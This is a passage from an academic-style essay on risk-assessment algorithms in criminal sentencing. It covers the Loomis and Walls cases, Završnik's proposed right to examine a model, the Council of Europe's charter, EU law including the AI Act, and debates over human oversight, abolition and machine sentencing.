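The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Presentence reports must warn them that:

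- the company keeps the formula secret;
- the scores describe groups and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- it was developed for corrections staff, and sentencing was not its purpose.

These limits are hard to apply. The court still allows judges to use a score when considering whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and for a defendant like Loomis the alternative was prison. The court also relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them, and an appeal court can't repeat the hearing without the score.

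Being able to check the answers also protects a defendant less than it seems to. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, inferred parts of the COMPAS formula from public data. They disagreed with some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains, but concluded that scores may often be miscomputed. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but not that the software had counted them properly.

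Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court didn't understand the tool. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. She also cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, courts gain little predictive accuracy by accepting a secret formula.

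A year later the Kansas Court of Appeals decided *State v Walls* (2017). John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and received probation. A widely used questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), rated him high risk, so the judge had him supervised by community corrections instead of ordinary court officers. Walls objected that he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. He asked for the completed questionnaire and got only its cover page. The appeal court ruled that withholding the rest violated both a Kansas statute and his right to due process.

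| | Loomis | Walls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Prison or probation | Who supervises probation |
| Already disclosed | Scores, 21 questions and answers | Cover page with scores by general area |
| Further disclosure ordered | None | Questions, answers and points for each |
| Secret formula | Stays secret | Proprietary material excluded from the order |
| Result | Sentence stands | New sentencing |

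The Kansas judges mostly gave Walls what Loomis already had, although Završnik calls the two rulings opposite. The important addition was the number of points for each answer. If a tool simply adds up points, a defendant can use these numbers to see which answers raised the total and by how much, but not whether the points were sensible. The Walls decision is also unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent.

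Završnik would go further. He thinks a convicted person facing a probation decision should be able to question everything from the data to the design of the model. He compares a secret model to an anonymous witness, because in both cases the defence can't question the source of damaging information. The European Convention on Human Rights gives an accused person the right to examine witnesses, and the European Court of Human Rights used to find a trial unfair if a conviction rested solely or decisively on a statement the defence couldn't test. Since *Al-Khawaja and Tahery* (2011), it has also considered whether the evidence was necessary and whether other safeguards made up for the disadvantage to the defence. Završnik would accept opaque models only as a last resort and under similarly strict conditions.

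The comparison works for reliability, but the European cases Završnik relies on concern evidence of guilt, while courts usually use a risk score after conviction to judge what the person might do next. A formula is also easier to test than a hidden witness, because an independent expert can run it on thousands of old cases. Loomis might have lost even under the European approach, since the Wisconsin court found that his score was not decisive. The comparison would help most where a score clearly determines the outcome.

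### Who decides, and whether judges listen

Developers make several choices that affect a risk score before a judge sees it. They choose the data, which for COMPAS meant comparing Wisconsin defendants with a national sample. They also choose which outcome to predict. Pennsylvania's Sentencing Commission switched from rearrest to reconviction after members of the public objected that arrests partly reflect racial profiling. Finally, developers choose the cut-offs. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged when ProPublica counted both medium and high scores, and three times as likely when it counted only high scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the cut-off a normative choice, since courts would jail more harmless people with a lower one and release more dangerous people with a higher one.

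Ugwudike argues that this gives developers power over people who have no say in the design. Developers can build their own values into a tool, and trade secrecy protects those choices from scrutiny. Završnik, writing in 2020, was more concerned with judges' loss of discretion. Drawing on Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare, he calls removing discretion "a double-edged sword", because it stops officials from discriminating but also from bending a rule when the circumstances call for it. He points to mandatory minimum sentences in the United States, which some civil rights activists supported as a remedy for biased judges. The mandatory minimums made sentences harsher for everyone, and racial disparities got worse.

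Pennsylvania shows that developers' power has limits. The developer there was a public agency, which held hearings and received more than 100 submissions, most of them hostile. It dropped a score for violent crime that produced too many false positives, and eventually stopped showing judges any score. For people at low or high risk, the final version of the tool prints "Additional Information", which suggests that the judge order a presentence report. For everyone else, it prints "NA".

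Hardly any judges paid attention to the tool. Pruss interviewed 15 of them in five counties, and only two regularly looked at the result. Neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge didn't believe the tool was in use in the county and rang a supervisor during the interview to check. Others called it useless, or said a formula would keep them from seeing the humanity of the person in front of them. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but they were probably more interested in such tools than most. The Commission's own figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

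This is hard to reconcile with Završnik's criticism that the Loomis court ignored the strength of automation bias. But Pennsylvania is a weak test of how strong that bias is, because judges can't defer to a number they aren't shown.

Studies of tools that give judges a clear recommendation provide better evidence. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges decided some of the 1,891 cases with the Public Safety Assessment and others without it. When judges had the tool, they followed its advice 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without it. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence shrank over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. Most of the good studies cover a few American tools, so the findings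 may not hold for others.

Judges can treat defendants unequally even when average effects are small. Judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, according to research Pruss cites, judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release. In both states the harm came from judges using their discretion, which Završnik wants to protect.

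A score can also control a decision whether or not the judge trusts it. Kansas law allowed community corrections for someone like Walls only if the LSI-R rated him at least a moderate risk. If he had scored low, a judge who thought him dangerous could not have ordered it. Whoever set that cut-off had already decided which kinds of supervision the judge could order.

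## Remedies, law and reception

Kansas law made John Walls's supervision depend on a score, which settled part of his case before he came to court. Završnik suggests remedies both for the courtroom, where they concern what a defendant may question, and for the earlier stage when an authority designs or buys a tool. His suggestions for the courtroom are more definite.

### What Završnik proposes

According to Rochow, Završnik argues in the 2021 article that digital tools should only support judges. His 2020 paper goes into more detail. Its most concrete proposal is a right to question a model's data and design, which he derives from the right to examine witnesses.

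In the same paper he calls transparency little more than an illusion for now, because even the people who build machine learning systems often can't follow how they reach a result. A right to examine a model could be useful even when the model is incomprehensible, as a condition of use. If the defence can't examine the model, the court shouldn't normally rely on its score. When the score comes from a simple table of points, the same right gives the defendant a usable explanation, much as the Kansas ruling did for Walls.

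This right would help defendants less when software works in the background. Georgia, Poland, Serbia and Slovakia use programs to assign cases to judges, and a study Završnik cites found that none of the four gives access to the algorithm or its source code. Even the judges can't see how the programs assign cases. In countries where defendants have a right to a randomly selected judge, someone must be able to check that the selection is random, and an independent auditor could do that better than a defendant.

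Završnik wants a public political debate before a government hands part of its justice system to a private company, since the real motive may be a shrinking budget or a backlog of cases. He also wants lawyers and other social scientists to work more closely with computer scientists, but doesn't say who would organise this or whether the lawyers could veto a system. He concedes that responsibility may be so divided among those who prepare the data, write the code and run the system that nobody's conduct meets the legal threshold for liability. Someone harmed by a wrong score would then have no obvious person to sue.

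Završnik is also wary of removing human discretion, and cites Eubanks's work on welfare offices. He acknowledges that people who have suffered from discretion may disagree, citing Sherry Turkle's claim that disadvantaged African Americans would choose a computerised judge over a human one if they saw the courts as discriminatory.

Završnik replies by citing the history of mandatory minimum sentences. But legislators chose those minimums when they wanted to be tough on crime, so the history is better evidence of what happens when harsh rules bind judges than when lenient rules do.

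### The Council of Europe's charter

Završnik also helped to prepare an official set of principles. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, is separate from the European Union and has a body called the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). He gave his 2018 slide talk on the day CEPEJ held a study session on AI and the courts. That December, CEPEJ adopted its ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, on which he had collaborated. CEPEJ lists five principles:

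- respect for fundamental rights;
- non-discrimination;
- quality and security, which includes using certified sources;
- transparency, impartiality and fairness;
- user control, so that people who use a tool understand their choices and make them themselves.

In a note issued with the charter, CEPEJ (2018) explains what these mean in practice. Teams of judges, social scientists and computer researchers should help to design and apply the tools. Authorities or independent experts should be able to audit them, and CEPEJ encourages a certification scheme with regular renewals. A judge should be able to look up the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it in light of the particular case.

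The CEPEJ note matches Završnik's proposals on mixed teams and the judge's freedom to depart from a result. Its tone is more welcoming than his, since CEPEJ thinks AI in the courts deserves encouragement if authorities use it responsibly. The note also assigns auditing to authorities and experts, whereas Završnik would let the convicted person question the model.

The charter is a statement of principles, so a court that ignores it faces no penalty. CEPEJ has since tried to make it more practical with its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), first adopted in 2023, which turns the principles into 29 questions for the court officials who buy or commission software. Some answers bring up a warning to reconsider the system, for instance if nobody has clearly defined the problem it should solve. The officials fill in the form themselves or ask the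 supplier to do it as part of a bid. Suppliers have a reason to give reassuring answers, so the tool's usefulness depends heavily on the supervisory group, which CEPEJ recommends should discuss the completed form.

Others at the Council of Europe wanted binding rules. *Justice by algorithm* (2020), a committee report for the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), called on member states to pass national laws, register every public-sector AI application, and confirm that each one works before using it. It also urged governments not to limit their policy goals to problems that AI can address. This last recommendation would answer Završnik's complaint that forecasts of street crime draw attention away from financial crime.

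*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) still includes the charter in the framework for judges and prosecutors, alongside the EU's AI Act and a newer Council of Europe convention on AI.

### European Union law

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or otherwise significantly affect them. National or EU law may authorise exceptions but must provide safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene.

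Završnik concludes from the Directive that a judicial decision made entirely by an algorithm can never be legal, but Article 11 lets a legislature authorise such decisions. The right to a fair trial before an independent tribunal is probably a stronger obstacle, because an ordinary statute can't remove it. Article 11 also does little to restrict tools like COMPAS, since a judge who reads a score and then passes sentence has not made a solely automated decision.

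The AI Act of 2024 goes further by banning one kind of forecast. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

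The Act's preamble justifies the ban with the presumption of innocence and adds that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. Završnik had invoked the same principle for Robert McDaniel, the man on Chicago's list, although it fit his case less well. EU lawmakers have now used it to support a rule that applies before anyone is accused.

The ban is narrower than it looks because it covers only risk assessments based "solely" on profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, which describes almost any individual risk score. But a European police force that changed some of the names on its list by hand, as Chicago's headquarters did, could argue that the list was no longer based solely on profiling. Programs like PredPol are more clearly outside the ban because they assess places rather than people.

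Individual risk assessments that the police are still allowed to use generally count as "high-risk" under the Act. So do systems that help judges to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case. This category probably includes risk scores at sentencing. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

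A person harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in making it. This falls well short of the right Završnik wants, because it doesn't give the defence access to the system's data or design. The public also can't look up police systems, which are listed in a closed section of the EU's register.

The Act set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so a defendant can't rely on the original date.

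Simple tools may also fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and it is unclear whether this exclusion covers a table of points whose weights come from reconviction statistics. Most risk assessment tools in US courts are roughly of this kind. A European court could therefore adopt one and face fewer duties than if it chose a machine learning system, although the effect on the defendant might be the same.

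### Relying on a human to say no

The charter and both EU laws rely on a person who can overrule the machine. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this safeguard usually fails. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world and sorted them by the kind of oversight they call for.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
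|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's general data protection law |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | The Loomis ruling |
| Require "meaningful" oversight | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

An authority can avoid the first kind of rule by having an official rubber-stamp the result. The second works only if officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release. The third kind of rule doesn't define "meaningful". The documents suggest that overseers should understand the algorithm, be free to disagree with it and avoid depending on it, but Green thinks these conditions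 either don't improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

Green also complains that having a human in the process makes a bad system look acceptable. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to catch it.

Završnik criticises the Loomis court for ignoring automation bias, yet he wants human judgement to remain the safeguard, and the charter he worked on leaves the final decision to the judge. The stronger automation bias is, the less protection this safeguard offers. The AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

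A tool's purpose can make its results even harder to overrule. PACE repeats an objection by the campaign group Big Brother Watch to HART, a system that Durham police in England used to sort arrested people by their risk of reoffending. If police want a tool to flag dangerous people whom officers would miss, an officer who sees no danger has little reason to think the tool is wrong.

Green's case is weaker for sentencing than for bail. Much of the evidence measures whether human overrides made predictions more accurate. That is a reasonable test for bail when the judge may consider only the risks of flight and rearrest, but a sentencing judge who departs from a score may be giving weight to what the offender deserves. Green also cites a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. So oversight can work in some settings, and the practical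 problem is to find out which ones.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to adopt an algorithm would first have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Pennsylvania's hearings on its sentencing tool came fairly close to this, but judges mostly ignored the final version, so public review doesn't guarantee a useful tool.

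### Repair, abolition or a machine that sentences

Ugwudike doubts that better technology can solve the problem. Developers can adjust biased data, audit a tool or make its results easier to explain, and these methods can help. In one study Ugwudike discusses, researchers kept features associated with race in a risk model, corrected for their influence and got more equal error rates without losing much accuracy. But a fully explainable tool can still be unjust, for instance because it learned from arrests that reflected racial bias. Završnik's right to examine the model has the same limit, since it might expose such a bias without giving the court anything better to use.

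Ugwudike wants binding standards for the design of these tools and money to help the groups they harm take part in the design. Ugwudike also wants authorities to deal with discriminatory arrests first and, until they do, to consider leaving criminal history out of the tools, both as a predictor and as the measure of reoffending. Without arrests or convictions, developers would have no official measure of reoffending to predict, so this last suggestion would amount to suspending most risk assessment tools until policing became fair.

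Schwerzmann (2021), in *Abolish! Against the Use of Risk Assessment Algorithms at Sentencing*, calls for abolition for three reasons. A risk score reduces a person's future to their past. Decisions based on the score then produce records that seem to confirm it. Finally, the tools turn justice into managing risks to society, which exposes Black and brown people to prison and poverty for the sake of other people's safety.

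Suppose a court imprisons 100 people with high scores, 40 of whom would not have reoffended. Nobody sees those 40 mistakes. If the court releases 100 people with low scores and 20 reoffend, all 20 appear in the records. A developer who updates the tool from these records sees only the cases where it was too lenient, so courts using the next version imprison more people.

This would happen if courts followed the scores strictly, but they don't. ProPublica could estimate how many people COMPAS had wrongly flagged in Broward County because many people with high scores were free and didn't reoffend. The more closely judges follow a tool, the fewer such cases there are, and the stronger Schwerzmann's argument becomes.

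The other two reasons depend more on what justice is. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, Schwerzmann holds that justice must concern a unique person in a unique situation, and that any definition without this at its core is incompatible with democracy. This resembles Završnik's concern for the story of the case. Taken strictly, though, it would also make fixed penalties and sentencing guidelines unjust, and democracies used those long before they had risk scores. Završnik doesn't call for a ban, and his complaint about lost narratives doesn't require one if judges still hear the whole case.

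Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends using a program to set the sentence itself, which is more drastic than using a risk score. Critics say such a program can't consider everything that makes a case unique. Thomsen replies that most facts about a case, such as the offender's hair colour, are irrelevant. People can use a theory of just punishment to identify the relevant facts and write them into the program, which would weigh them more consistently than a judge. Thomsen thinks the program shouldn't learn from past sentences, because courts have generally punished too harshly and it would copy them.

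People disagree about which theory of punishment is right, so Thomsen suggests combining several. Suppose we give one theory a 45% chance of being true, a second 30% and a third 25%, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is about 101 days:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101

Thomsen says a real version would need to be more complicated, because many theories treat a sentence that is too long as a worse mistake than one that is too short.

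The program would leave a good deal to people, even though it looks like the opposite of Završnik's position. A judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer. The judge could consider much of the story of the case at that step, but could no longer decide how much it counted.

Thomsen ends up doubting that anyone should build the program. Politicians in many countries win votes by promising harsher punishment, and judges soften the results. A sentencing program would probably reflect the politicians' preferences, with no judge to moderate them. Završnik's example of mandatory minimums supports this prediction. It also counts against Green's proposal, because a public that wants harsher sentences could approve a harsh algorithm.

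### How other writers use the article

Some writers cite the 2021 article mainly to support the general claim that algorithms pose problems for criminal justice. Anastasopoulou (2025), in *Exploring algorithmic governance*, cites it in a footnote to a statement that these challenges are serious, without discussing a particular argument. Her own reasoning is similar to Završnik's. She argues that officials used to judge individual cases, but algorithms now sort people by risk, and that discretion then moves to the people who design the software and analyse the data.

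Rochow questions whether numbers replace stories in court, which is a more useful response because researchers can test it by watching what judges and lawyers do with a score.

Ugwudike instead cites the 2020 paper for the view that these tools could destroy due process rights unless designers build those rights in. Završnik does ask in that paper how to design systems that respect human rights, but his main proposal is to give the defence a right to challenge the model, so that a defendant wouldn't have to trust the designers' work.
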